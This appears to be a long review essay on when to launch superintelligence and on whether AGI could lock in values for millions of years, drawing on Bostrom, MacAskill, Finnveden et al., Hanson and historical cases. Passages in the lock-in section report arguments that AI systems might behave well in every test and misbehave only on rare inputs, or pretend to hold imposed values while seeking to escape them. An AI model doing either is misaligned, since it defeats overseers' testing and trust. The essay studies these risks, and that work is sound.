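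Extra years may also be worth less to people who already expect to live a long time. Few of us would accept a coin flip that either doubled our remaining life or ended it immediately. Bostrom uses a typical estimate from health economics, on which a life twice as long is worth about 1.67 times as much, so the coin flip is worth only 84 per cent of the life we already have. But the same estimate lowers the threshold for the simple choice between launching now and never launching only from 97 to about 93 per cent. With all these adjustments, if the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, it would still be 21 per cent at the best time to launch.

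The model overstates the harm of a one-year delay by a factor of about three because it assumes a constant death rate of 2.5 per cent a year. This rate gives the right average lifespan but puts too many of the deaths in the first few years. If 170,000 people die each day, about 62 million die each year, or roughly 0.75 per cent of the world's population.

### Fast development, then a pause

Researchers may learn more about safety once they have the system to study. In a more elaborate model, Bostrom separates the time it takes to develop AGI from any pause before people deploy it. In one scenario, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 5 per cent a year until then. Once researchers have the system, the risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for about four months, then at 25 per cent a year for another year, and more slowly after that. If the risk starts at 20 per cent, the best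 pause is about nine months.

If people could also choose how quickly to develop AGI, the best plan in this scenario would be to have it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years before deploying it, 3.7 years earlier than the default. If the risk started at 80 per cent, the best plan would be to deploy 2.2 years later than the default. Bostrom's slogan for the general strategy is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", but he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

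This argument for acceleration is stronger when the danger is a technical fault than when it is lock-in. Tests reveal little about how a government would use the system, and someone would already control it during the pause.

### Who gains most from speed

An eighty-year-old with heart disease has much less time to wait than a healthy student, and someone in constant pain has less to lose from a failed launch. The old, the sick and the poor should therefore generally prefer an earlier launch, if they consider only their own interests. Many people think benefits to the worse off deserve extra weight, a view called prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that this extra weight is a reason to go faster than the other models recommend.

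Bostrom considers the objection that people who reach seventy have already had a full life. If so, the young would have the stronger claim, and the best launch date would be much later. He suspects this intuition comes from the illness and loneliness of old age, which superintelligence might remove. Even now, people in their eighties seem to value their remaining time. When researchers asked hospital patients aged 80 and over how much of their last year they would trade for excellent health, over two-thirds would part with a month at most.

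The prioritarian argument depends on the worse off sharing in the gains. One commenter asked why the models assume that everyone will live longer. If a small group controlled the technology, it could keep life-extending treatments for itself, or extend other people's lives on terms they would hate. Priority for the worse off might then be a reason for delay, since the poor and powerless would probably suffer most under a bad lock-in.

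### A long life under bad values

In these models, catastrophe means everyone dies. Bostrom notes that people might survive a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with ours. The tolerable probability of launching one could therefore be even higher than the tolerable probability of extinction, plausibly as high as 100 per cent. But the survivors might have to live for 1,400 years under values that make them miserable.

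Bostrom's quality weight can be adapted to represent a life worse than death, though he does not use it this way. His general condition assumes that both weights are positive, so this case has to be worked out from the expected totals. Let an ordinary year be worth 1, both now and after a successful launch, and a year under the lock-in be worth q. At q = 0, living under the lock-in is no better than being dead. At q = −1, each year is as bad as an ordinary year is good.

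How bad the lock-in must be before speed loses depends on the alternative:

| Launching now leads to | The alternative | Speed loses if q is below |
|---|---|---|
| Certain lock-in | Never launching | 0.03 |
| Certain lock-in | Waiting ten years and avoiding lock-in | 0.79 |
| 5.1% chance of lock-in | Launching a year later with a 5% chance | −9.7 |

In the first row, 1,400 years at 3 per cent of ordinary quality count the same as 40 ordinary years. Few people would be indifferent between those two lives, which is a reason to doubt that multiplying quality by length works at such extremes. In the second row, about 22 per cent of people die during the ten-year wait, but everyone else gets a long life of ordinary quality. The average is about 1,100 ordinary years, so a regime that made life only a quarter worse would justify waiting.

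The third row is the original policy, on the assumption that lock-in is the only danger. Launching now is worth

1,400 × (1 − 0.051 × (1 − q))

and launching a year later is worth about

1 + 0.975 × 1,400 × (1 − 0.05 × (1 − q))

because 2.5 per cent of people die in the meantime. The two are equal when q is about −9.7. Each year under the lock-in would have to be nearly ten times as bad as an ordinary year is good before the policy stopped being worth adopting. With the actual death rate of 0.75 per cent, it would have to be about four times as bad.

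For a lock-in that halves the quality of life, the break-even increase in probability is about 5 percentage points, or a little over 1 point at the actual death rate. On the impersonal view, with a million-year future, it was 2 in a million. The gap arises because a year's delay shortens the long-run future by only a millionth, but people who die that year lose everything they stood to gain. Assuming even longer lives changes the result little, because people would also have more to lose from a lock-in. If only people alive today count, a tyranny that lasts a million years is no worse than one that ends when the last person born before 2027 dies.

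A commenter on the paper thought lives worse than death deserved much more attention. He argued that if the powerful align AI to themselves, they could keep everyone else in inescapable servitude, and that nothing in history suggests they would be kind. Another replied that servitude has no economic purpose once machines do all work better than people. That removes one motive, but a third commenter pointed out that some people enjoy dominating others. Nobody in the exchange could say how likely such a regime would be, and its likelihood matters as much as its cruelty. At a 50 per cent chance of lock-in, launching now would be worse than never launching if q were below about −0.94.

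### Consent and concern for descendants

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström criticises Bostrom's analysis for omitting the concern that people alive today have for future generations. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1 per cent chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. Bostrom does discuss concern for family, but only for relatives who already exist. He thinks its effects may roughly cancel out, because grandparents might want to wait for their grandchildren's sake and young people might want to hurry for their parents' sake. Nothing similar offsets concern for people not yet born.

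Even moderate concern for later generations makes a large difference. One commenter supposed that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of them all. In the earlier example, the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting almost 20 years instead of 9.4 lowers life expectancy by a tenth and reduces the risk at launch from 19 to about 6 per cent.

Häggström also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the agreement of at least a solid majority of the world's population. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* similarly objected that a planner seems to decide for the patient in the surgery comparison. Bostrom replied that a patient can make the final decision and still want an analysis of the risks, and that one can study a choice's consequences without settling who should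 make it. His reply answers the charge that the calculation itself is paternalistic, but it doesn't give a company or government the right to act on the result. People could reasonably demand more say over a permanent lock-in than over an operation that affects only themselves.

Another commenter pointed out that the models treat a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 97 per cent of people, with the rest living for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second outcome monstrous, yet anyone who cares at all about future generations should prefer it, because the survivors could have descendants. Bostrom replied that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if the numbers are the same, and that some people object to unequal outcomes as well as to unequal chances. He acknowledges that his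 models leave out both considerations.

The choice of moral view drew the angriest criticism. One commenter called it sociopathic to treat human extinction as bad only for those alive at the time, and said that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have risked everything for a slim chance of immortality. Häggström calls Bostrom's statement that he is merely adopting one perspective a "deniability clause", and fears that policymakers will take the results literally. Bostrom does not claim that the person-affecting view is correct, but thinks it may be one part of a more plausible position, or one faction in a "moral parliament", where several moral theories share influence over a decision. He also told critics that his earlier papers had studied the impersonal view in the same way, and that voters and governments care much less about distant generations than that view requires.

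Some readers defended the person-affecting view more firmly than he did. One reader argued that if 10²³ possible future people count, the billions now alive count for almost nothing, and that no acceptable morality treats them that way. He thought a government that blocks a cure harms the patients who die without it. But he admitted that his own case for acceleration depends largely on the risk being low. A critic replied that failing to provide a cure is different from causing a disease. Another defender noted that most people care chiefly about themselves, their families and their friends. That may well be true, but people can care less about future generations and still care whether there are any.

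People who give most weight to those now alive could also help them by speeding up medicine without speeding up AGI. Bostrom finds that better medicine would make longer delays worthwhile. If AGI were available now with a 50 per cent risk, the optimal pause in his model would be 1.3 years with 3 per cent discounting. If other treatments had already reduced mortality to the level he expects from superintelligence, the optimal pause would be 6.3 years, or 14.9 with 1.5 per cent discounting. A commenter objected that he never estimates how likely such treatments are. Bostrom replied that progress on them has been slow so far, but agreed that improving longevity medicine, or methods of preserving people at very low temperatures after death, would be a good way to reduce the harm of waiting.

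## Arguments that values could be fixed for millions of years

A lock-in can outweigh a year of progress by a wide margin only if it lasts far longer than any government has. *AGI and Lock-in* makes the fullest case that a lock-in could last that long, building on Riedel's earlier draft of the argument, *Value lock-in notes* (2021). Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that with AGI, people could build an institution that pursued almost any chosen values for at least millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They say much less about how likely anyone is to build one.

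An institution with a constant yearly risk of collapse has an even chance of lasting a thousand years if that risk is about 7 in 10,000, and a million years if it is about 7 in 10 million. Nobody could establish a rate that low by counting past governments, so the argument depends on whether AGI would remove the causes of collapse.

Finnveden and his co-authors assume AGI that can match any particular person at every task, at no greater cost, but their argument does not require superintelligence. They also do not claim that lock-in would be possible as soon as AGI arrives, since developing systems that are stable enough might take longer. The last step of their argument assumes an institution that already has uncontested military and economic power, perhaps because most of the world's major powers agreed to create it. The argument therefore addresses how such an institution could keep power,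 not how it would gain it.

### Preserving the values

Before writing, people passed on their values by memory, and each generation introduced errors. Writing lasts longer but leaves out most of what the writer thought. We can't ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would say about a technology invented two thousand years later. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect AGI to make it possible to store an entire mind. This could be a whole-brain emulation (a working computer copy of a particular human brain) or an AI system that had spent a long time discussing hard cases with an institution's founders. When a new dilemma came up, the institution would run the stored mind and ask it what to do.

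Digital copies also develop errors, but an institution can repair them by comparing copies. Suppose 31 computers each store the same file of 10¹⁵ bits, about 125 terabytes. Every bit in every copy has a 1 per cent chance of flipping each year, which is far worse than real hardware. Once a year the computers compare copies and reset each bit to the majority value. An error survives only if at least 16 copies have the same bit wrong in the same year. Over a million years, the chance that even one bit in the file goes permanently wrong is about 0.3 per cent. Adding just four copies would give about the same reliability over a billion years.

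Error-correcting codes protect data more efficiently than plain copying, and redundancy can also protect running programs. The institution splits a computation into parts, runs each part on several machines and passes on the most common answer. A computation of w steps then takes on the order of w log w steps, which is feasible even when w is enormous.

These methods assume that errors in different copies are independent, but a meteor strike could destroy every copy kept in one building. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman therefore suggest spreading the copies around the world and replacing any that are lost, so that only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action could destroy them all.

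### Carrying them out

A perfect record of the founders' wishes has no effect unless someone carries them out. Every regime so far has depended on soldiers and officials who had their own ambitions. AGI systems could do those jobs instead, if someone could align them with the institution's values and keep them aligned.

*AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to do this reliably, but argues that lock-in requires solving only an easier version of the problem. The systems could be of roughly human ability, and they could be slow and expensive, because a dominant institution could ban faster rivals. Their values also would not have to match the founders' exactly. A system that enforced a ban on weapons of mass destruction could judge a few borderline cases differently from its designers and still stop every serious violation.

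Staying aligned is harder to guarantee. Error correction ensures that a program runs as written, but a program written to learn can still change as it runs. Human values seem to consist of many habits and intuitions mixed in with everything else we know. If AI systems store their goals the same way, learning new facts might sometimes alter those goals.

An institution could limit this drift by going back to earlier copies. Suppose an AI system spends years designing power stations. A copy without that experience could check each design for danger, and the institution could reset the designer to a tested state whenever the work allowed. For a major decision, the institution could start several copies of the original system, explain the situation to each in a different order and see whether they agreed. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could call up the ghosts of Madison and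 Hamilton.

Voting among copies removes random drift but not drift that affects every copy in the same way. If one argument persuades every system that hears it, the vote will be unanimous. An original copy that has not heard the argument could tell that the others had changed, but perhaps not whether they had made a mistake or learned something. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that a sufficiently cautious institution could keep its systems away from such arguments. It could halt progress in philosophy and, if necessary, all technological change, which could allow even an incoherent set of values to survive.

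That answer makes lock-in more feasible, but it also suggests the easiest values to preserve are those whose holders refuse to examine them. These are probably not the best values to keep for a million years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman add that careful reflection might lead everyone to similar conclusions, whatever their starting point. If so, only institutions that refused to pursue some lines of thought could keep different values indefinitely.

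Testing also has a limit, because a disloyal system might behave well in every test and misbehave only when it received an input the testers couldn't produce, such as the factors of an extremely large number. The institution could supervise its systems closely whenever such an input appeared, or try to read their goals from their internal computations. Finnveden and his co-authors think it more likely than not that an institution willing to commit the resources could eventually build AGI that was transparent enough.

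### Removing the causes of past change

*AGI and Lock-in* then asks why earlier governments failed to last, and whether the same causes would still operate:

| Cause | How it has changed societies | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Ageing and death | New leaders and generations have different views | Medicine that stops ageing, or AI systems that run indefinitely |
| Revolt | Soldiers change sides, or rebels defeat them | Loyal AI systems that do the work of the army and police and far outnumber any rebels |
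| Invasion and foreign influence | Enemies conquer a state, or its citizens see that others live better | A world government or something equally broad |
| New technology | Inventions favour new values or help new ideas spread | The discovery of all major technologies, or a lead too large for any invention to overturn |
| Natural disasters | Food and other resources run out | Backups in many places and energy that does not depend on sunlight |

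Removing only one of these causes of change might achieve little. The economist Bryan Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years. The two claims are compatible, because most dictators may lose power for other reasons, such as the army changing sides, long before they would die of old age.

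Constant surveillance could prevent revolt, though it would be expensive at first. At the 2022 prices Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman quote, $10 an hour rents at least about as much computing power as a human brain has. Having a human-level system watch each of eight billion people 24 hours a day would therefore cost about $700 trillion a year, several times what the world produces. The price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 each decade, and a hundredfold drop would reduce the annual cost to $7 trillion. AGI might also make the world much richer.

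A dominant institution could probably manage with much less surveillance. It would have to stop anyone else from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or leaving for unclaimed parts of space. The main uncertainty is cybersecurity, because a single hack might do more damage if one institution runs everything.

Natural disasters matter more over millions of years than in ordinary politics. Ord has estimated the natural existential risk to humanity at about 1 in 10,000 per century. At a constant rate, that would give humanity about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a million years. An AI civilisation should have better odds, since it would be immune to biological pandemics and could survive several years without sunlight after an asteroid strike or volcanic eruption.

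### Confidence for different durations

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are confident in the first and last steps, preserving information and preventing disruption. They are less sure that AI systems would stay faithful to their goals. They know of no credible objection to complete stability but can't rule out every possible source of drift.

They are most confident that lock-in is feasible for a civilisation that stays on Earth for millions of years, because it could avoid drift by giving up progress. For the acceleration decision, this means the lock-in with the strongest case for feasibility might also be one of those that lose the most value. A society that never left Earth would lose almost all the value included in calculations that assume galaxies are settled.

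To last for billions of years, a civilisation would have to leave Earth before the sun made it uninhabitable, which would require more technology than we have now. It might also encounter aliens or unforeseen physical events. Aliens seem the most likely of these to end a lock-in, though probably not for billions of years. Leaving aliens aside, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years. They would give at least a 20 per cent probability that such a society is feasible, which is different from the probability that anyone will build one.

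### Lock-in without a single ruler

*AGI and Lock-in* assumes an institution that dominates the world from the start, but MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* describes ways for values to last without one. A country could use AGI to enforce a constitution within its borders, and the constitution might last as long as the country kept its share of world power. Two countries could make a permanent treaty if each could verify that the other's military and police systems would obey it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) adds that a country might make an irrevocable commitment on its own, such as a promise to retaliate against an attack even if retaliating would greatly harm the country itself.

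Immortality would let whoever holds power when AGI arrives keep it. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the army and the police with copies of himself. Even a ruler who doesn't care what happens after death would have a selfish reason to make the regime last if he expected to live forever.

Rulers could also choose the values of the people who come after them. MacAskill expects most new beings to be AI systems whose designers will choose their preferences, and he thinks parents may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. A dictator would not need secret police if every citizen had been designed to approve of him. Values could also become fixed in a democracy. If moral progress depends partly on young people rejecting their parents' beliefs, a generation that designed its successors to agree with it might unintentionally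 end that progress.

Adults might fix their own values too. Someone could choose to become so certain of a religion that no later evidence could change their mind, or to permanently want to obey a particular teacher. People might do this under social pressure, to prove that they could never adopt a view their community hates. This becomes a long-term problem if these people also stay in power.

Settling space could fix the distribution of power even if nobody intended it to. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever gets them first can keep them indefinitely. Allocating them first come, first served would favour whoever was most powerful at the time, and auctioning them would favour the richest. MacAskill thinks settlement could happen soon after AI starts to improve very quickly. He estimates that the sun produces enough energy in minutes or hours to send small spacecraft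 at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and every reachable galaxy.

This would fix many groups' shares of the future rather than one set of values, so the loss fraction would depend on how much territory went to groups with bad values.

### Lock-in escape velocity

A regime does not need all these technologies at the start. It reaches what MacAskill calls *lock-in escape velocity* when each period of secure power is long enough to obtain a longer one. MacAskill and Assadi's dictator, for example, used ten secure years to gain another twenty.

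Suppose the regime has a 10 per cent chance of losing power in each period. If every period lasted ten years, it would have about a 35 per cent chance of surviving a century and almost no chance of surviving a thousand years. If instead the first period lasts ten years and each later period is twice as long as the one before, 17 periods cover more than a million years, and the regime has about a 17 per cent chance of surviving them all. If the risk also halves from one period to the next, it has about an 81 per cent chance of lasting indefinitely. These figures are invented, but they show why a regime's first decades might be weak evidence of how long it will last.

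The decisive moment might therefore come before anyone could build a permanent institution. MacAskill thinks it is probably already possible to reach escape velocity. He suggests that the American founders may have done so unknowingly, if the United States develops superintelligence first and builds its liberal values into AI-enforced institutions. This also makes it harder to say what a year's delay would achieve, since the year could fall before or after the decisive moment.

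### Competition between values

The economist Robin Hanson is much more sceptical. *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), his review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, argues that MacAskill combines two different processes. In the first, an immortal power with stable values takes over the world and stops anyone from departing from those values. In the second, many groups compete until the values best at surviving and spreading become the most common.

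Hanson thinks immortality alone would not be enough for a takeover. He notes that bacteria, which were thought to be immortal until recently, still compete. Cities, firms and nations can outlive any of their members, but their values change a great deal. Even software, which anyone can copy perfectly, tends to stop working well over time. He concludes that a takeover would need something like an AI system that very quickly became more capable than everyone else combined, which he thinks is unlikely. If one power did dominate Earth, he expects it would face competition from aliens in about a billion years.

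The mechanisms described in *AGI and Lock-in* address part of this. Firms and nations change partly because they consist of people with their own goals, and loyal AI systems could replace those people. Software usually goes wrong because people alter it or the systems around it change, and an institution could reload the original or keep those systems unchanged. But Hanson also doubts that AI systems will keep their values separate from everything else they learn, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are uncertain about this too. Hanson's point about aliens makes little difference here, because even a lock-in of a billion years would make the break-even probability tiny.

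His doubts about a takeover are harder to answer, because *AGI and Lock-in* assumes a dominant institution. MacAskill replies that if AI progress speeds up sharply, even a small lead could become decisive. He also thinks a treaty or a stable balance of power could fix values without a takeover. These replies make lock-in plausible without showing that it is likely.

A year's acceleration could change who wins a takeover, because that depends on who is ahead at a particular moment. But if competition always selects the same values in the end, a year's acceleration would probably only change when those values prevail. In that case λ would be close to zero, even if the result were dreadful.

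Hanson also warns that trying to prevent lock-in could cause it. MacAskill would like humanity to limit competition and spend centuries reflecting on its values before it makes any irreversible choices. Hanson thinks any power strong enough to enforce those limits might well make its own values permanent. The same objection would apply to a world authority that enforced a slower pace of technological progress. A treaty among independent countries would be less likely to cause lock-in, but easier to break.

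In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Karnofsky (2021), a grant-maker who writes about AI, agrees that technology could largely eliminate death, natural disasters and disorder within a society. He is less sure that it could eliminate attacks from outside. Two advanced governments could each have complete control at home and still have to keep changing because they feared each other.

He gives three reasons why that competition might end. The first country to automate research might turn a lead of a few months into the equivalent of several centuries of progress. The major powers might agree to divide up the galaxy and leave each other alone. Or space settlements might be easy to defend. MacAskill also relies on easy defence, but he acknowledges that past periods when defence was easy were temporary. Castles, for example, protected their owners until somebody invented a better way to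 attack them. For the balance to last, defence would have to remain easier than attack until people had invented all the important weapons.

Karnofsky thinks the future might be predictable in important ways even if competition continues. Digital beings that worked constantly and fought for every resource could crowd out all others and fill the galaxy. He also describes an alternative to both lock-in and this kind of competition, in which people deliberately protect diversity to keep the future open.

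Karnofsky thinks lock-in becomes more likely as time passes, because an open society has to keep rejecting permanence for as long as it lasts, while a society that wants permanence may need only a few years to achieve it. This argument works only if lock-in is irreversible and open societies cannot protect themselves equally well. He says he is far from confident in his reasoning and calls this one of the less developed parts of his case for the importance of the century.

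### Whether anyone could specify the values

Other critics doubt that AI systems could hold a fixed set of values. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that no consistent formal description can completely capture human values, because they are plural, and that any description would fit badly in the new situations that advanced AI systems create. It concludes that robust alignment would need values that keep developing through interaction with the world.

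This is a good reason to doubt that a fixed specification would serve humanity well. It is a weaker argument that lock-in is impossible, since a dictator who wants to preserve his own rule doesn't have to represent everyone's values. He could also stop the world from changing, so that fewer situations arose that his instructions didn't cover. A civilisation that wanted to grow and spread through space would find this harder.

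*Against Coercion* (2026) offers a more direct challenge. It argues that AI systems able to respond to reasons will treat values imposed by force as outside constraints, and will pretend to hold them while looking for ways to get rid of them. If so, error correction would work against the founders, because every backup would contain the same hidden disloyalty. The original system would also be disloyal, so it couldn't be used to judge the others.

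Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman would rely on tests and on reading the AI systems' internal computations to detect unintended values before handing over power. If that failed, they think AI systems with unintended values would probably end up in charge, and human politics would not continue as before. The difficulty of alignment is therefore a stronger argument against a particular ruler locking in their values than against lock-in in general, because the AI systems might lock in their own. But if the systems' values kept drifting, nobody's values would be locked in.

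### Why anyone would choose it

*AGI and Lock-in* gives no numerical probability that lock-in will happen. Its section on likelihood notes that a society with some fixed chance of stabilising each year will eventually do so, but mostly explains why people might want stability. Some authoritarian leaders have wanted lasting influence, and a libertarian movement might want permanent limits on interference with individual freedom. People with no idea what the future should look like could still want to protect the conditions for deciding. Almost everyone might agree to ban weapons that could end civilisation.

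Wealth would make stability easier to afford. If everyone could live in luxury whatever happened, people might be willing to spend much of their remaining wealth on protecting their values. Finnveden et al. consider disagreement between powerful groups a larger obstacle than cost. AGI might help overcome that disagreement too, because rivals could design a system to serve a compromise and give it the means to enforce the agreement.

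Leaders might also want stability just to survive. If AI made research and politics many times faster, people could live through decades' worth of upheaval in a single year. A government might build strong controls to get through that period safely, then find it easy to make them last much longer. On this account, faster change after AGI would increase the demand for lock-in. That gives some reason to worry about acceleration, though the abruptness of the change matters more than its start date.

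### Stated odds

MacAskill gives one of the few numerical estimates. He expects the variance in the value of the future (how widely the possible outcomes are spread around their average) to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI takeover.

The expected variance could fall by a third even if there were no chance of lock-in this century, so MacAskill's estimate should not be read as a one in three chance of lock-in. Suppose the future will be worth either 0 or 1, each with a probability of 50 per cent. A one in three chance that events this century settle the matter completely would reduce the expected variance by a third. The reduction would be the same if events this century settled nothing but were certain to change the odds from 50:50 to about 79:21 in one direction or the other. A future that looked bad in 2100 would then still have about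 a one in five chance of turning out well. MacAskill's estimate also includes every event with lasting effects, not just value lock-in.

The Effective Altruism Forum held a debate week in March 2025 on whether reducing the risk of extinction was a better use of extra effort than improving the futures in which we survive. Tremlett (2025) hosted a written discussion that week, *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, in which MacAskill called lock-in this century "quite a bit more likely" than extinction. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen's first reaction was that extinction was at least as likely, though he said he hadn't thought about it much and that it might depend on the meaning of lock-in.

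The comparison is hard to turn into a probability because the participants meant different things by extinction. MacAskill put the chance of passing a point of no return this century for all intelligent life from Earth at perhaps 1 to 5 per cent. Moorhouse counted surviving AI systems as life, and put the chance of literal extinction of such life at much less than 1 per cent. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, did not expect AI successors to count. He thought misaligned superintelligence was about 90 per cent likely to wipe out the biosphere this century unless governments enforced a global moratorium.

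Mogensen also shared Tarsney's worry that changes to values and institutions fade, while extinction is permanent. MacAskill replies that even extinction may have a smaller lasting effect than it seems to. He thinks there is a better than even chance that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation if humans died out and most other mammals survived. If no species did, he thinks there is about a 50 per cent chance that aliens would settle our part of space. If both chances were one half, our region would stay empty in only a quarter of cases. The case for preventing extinction therefore depends partly on what kind of civilisation would replace ours.

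Surveys of AI researchers are even less direct, and are a poor guide to the probability of value lock-in. AI Impacts, a group that studies expert opinion on AI, asked researchers in 2022 and 2023 how likely advanced AI was to have extremely bad long-run effects. The median answer was 5 per cent both times, while the mean fell from about 14 to 9 per cent. The question grouped extinction with other disasters, and respondents might not have counted a lock-in that lost 30 per cent of the future's value as extremely bad.

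### The change caused by a year's acceleration

The expected-value calculation needs Δp, the change that acceleration makes to the probability of lock-in. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of it. Finnveden et al.'s "AGI and Lock-in" discusses whether lock-in is feasible, and the forum participants compare its total probability with that of extinction. Dividing MacAskill's one-third estimate by a hundred years would give a third of a percentage point a year, but that is the average pace at which the future becomes settled, not the effect of AGI coming a year sooner.

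A rough model shows what an estimate would require. Let p be the probability of lock-in if nobody creates an adequate safeguard before AGI. Let s be the probability that people would have created one in the year that acceleration takes away. If technology moves forward by a year and institutions do not, then

Δp ≈ p × s

If p is 20 per cent and s is 1 per cent, Δp is 0.2 percentage points. That is a thousand times the break-even probability of 2 in a million for a million-year future with half its value at stake. A sceptic who thinks p is 1 in 1,000 would still get a Δp five times the break-even figure. With s at 1 per cent, acceleration would be worthwhile only if p were below 1 in 5,000, so doubts like Hanson's have to be very strong to settle the question on their own.

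The value of s is at least as uncertain as p, and the model leaves out the possibility that the lost year would have made things worse. A would-be dictator could use it to take control of an army, or a safeguard that already existed could collapse. If g is the probability that the year would have turned a safe outcome into a lock-in, the change becomes

Δp ≈ p × s − g

When p is 20 per cent and s is 1 per cent, acceleration reduces the risk if g is above 0.2 per cent. Whether g is above that figure depends on what governments and companies would do with the year, and the arguments about error correction and immortal rulers do not help to settle it.

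## The historical record of lasting values and institutions

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill compares society to molten glass, which people can shape only until it sets. The comparison rests on a historical claim of "early plasticity, later rigidity", which Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) lists among the book's contentious claims. To test this claim, we need to know how long values have lasted once powerful people adopted them, and whether other values could easily have won instead.

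### Confucianism and the abolition of slavery

MacAskill uses Confucianism as an example of values that became entrenched. Between the fifth and third centuries BC, rival Chinese states fought for supremacy while many schools of thought competed for their rulers' support. Confucius's followers believed in self-improvement. They also encouraged respect for parents and obedience to authority, according to A Happier World's *What is value lock-in*, a video script based on MacAskill's book. Confucianism seemed unlikely to prevail when the state of Qin conquered the others in 221 BC and governed by Legalism, a doctrine of strict laws and harsh punishments. But the Qin dynasty collapsed after fifteen years, and Emperor Wu of the Han dynasty, who ruled from 141 to 87 BC, gave Confucian learning official support. Later dynasties chose their officials through examinations on Confucian texts, a practice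 that lasted until 1905.

Historians disagree about how this happened. In *Witchcraft and the Rise of the First Confucian Empire* (2014), Liang Cai argues that Confucians were still a powerless minority under Wu, and gained power only because a witchcraft scandal at the end of his reign ruined many established families and left positions open. If she is right, two thousand years of official doctrine depended partly on an accident. A sceptic could reply that any large farming empire would have needed trained officials and a philosophy that praised obedience, so another school might have ended up teaching much the same values under a different name.

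How long Confucian values lasted depends on what counts as the same values. After the Han dynasty fell in AD 220, Buddhism and Daoism rivalled Confucianism at court for centuries. The version of Confucianism that later regained dominance owed a good deal to Buddhist ideas, and the twelfth-century scholar Zhu Xi's readings of the Confucian texts became the examination standard only in 1313. The texts kept their authority for about two thousand years, but this official interpretation lasted about six hundred. It ended largely because pressure from foreign powers with better weapons persuaded reformers that China needed a different kind of education.

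Slavery fits the glass comparison less well because it was rigid first and gave way later. It existed in many societies for thousands of years, yet almost every government banned it within two centuries of the first organised British campaign. Most eighteenth-century Britons who thought about the slave trade at all would have considered it unalterable, according to *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* (Wyman-McCarthy, 2023). When a small group of activists in London began to campaign against it in the late 1780s, nobody could have predicted how fast their movement would spread.

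That surprise is only weak evidence that abolition might never have happened, since people can fail to foresee something inevitable. MacAskill's stronger argument is that economic forces do not explain abolition and changing moral attitudes were a large part of the cause. He asks whether abolition was more like electricity, which people were almost bound to adopt once they had the idea, or like neckties, which spread across the world but easily might not have. He admits that this is hard to answer because abolition happened in a single worldwide wave, so there are no independent cases to compare.

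Historians have long debated whether economic decline explains British abolition. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), Eric Williams argued that Britain turned against slavery as its Caribbean colonies became less valuable. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the slave economy was still thriving when Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807. If Drescher is right, Parliament acted against Britain's economic interests, which makes the moral campaign more important in explaining abolition. Christopher Brown, whom 80,000 Hours interviewed about MacAskill's claim, argues in *Moral Capital* (2006) that losing the American colonies helped the campaign, because opposing slavery offered Britons a way to recover their moral standing. On that view, abolition depended partly on a war that could have ended differently.

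MacAskill's critics think his account of how societies change is too simple. *What We Owe the Past*, an essay in the journal *Logos*, calls his understanding of history naive and uses British abolition as its example. A history centred on London campaigners can also neglect the people they were trying to free. Enslaved people in the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, rose up in 1791 and forced an end to slavery there two years later, forty years before Parliament voted to end it in most British colonies. The uprising took place during the French Revolution, so it was not a fully independent case. But it suggests that there was more than one route to abolition, which makes a world without abolition somewhat harder to imagine.

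The campaigners who ended slavery may have brought abolition forward by, say, fifty years, or they may have changed the direction of history by ending a practice that would otherwise have lasted thousands of years more. The evidence does not show which of these happened.

### Pogroms six centuries apart

Economists have tried to avoid the problem of the single case by comparing many places. Voigtländer and Voth, in *Persecution Perpetuated* (2012), studied 325 German towns that had Jewish communities both in the Middle Ages and between the world wars. When the Black Death arrived in 1348, many Christians accused Jews of poisoning the wells, and 235 of these towns attacked their Jewish inhabitants. Voigtländer and Voth used the attacks as a sign of medieval antisemitism and looked for differences between the same towns nearly six hundred years later:

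| Later outcome | Towns with a medieval pogrom | Towns without one |
|---|---|---|
| Pogrom in the 1920s | 8.2% | 1.1% |
| Nazi share of the vote in May 1928 | 4.0% | 2.7% |
| Deportations per 100 Jews living there in 1933 | 35.6 | 24.2 |
| Synagogue damaged or destroyed in 1938 | 93.8% | 79.1% |

Towns with and without a medieval pogrom had grown at about the same rate and had about the same proportion of Jewish inhabitants in 1933. Voigtländer and Voth also compared each town with its nearest neighbours that had the opposite history, typically about 20 miles away, and again found more antisemitism where there had been a pogrom.

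Most of these communities had disappeared by 1550, so the prejudice seems to have lasted for generations with few or no Jews nearby. Parents may have passed it on, and customs may have helped sustain it. The Bavarian town of Deggendorf celebrated its 1337 attack every year until 1968.

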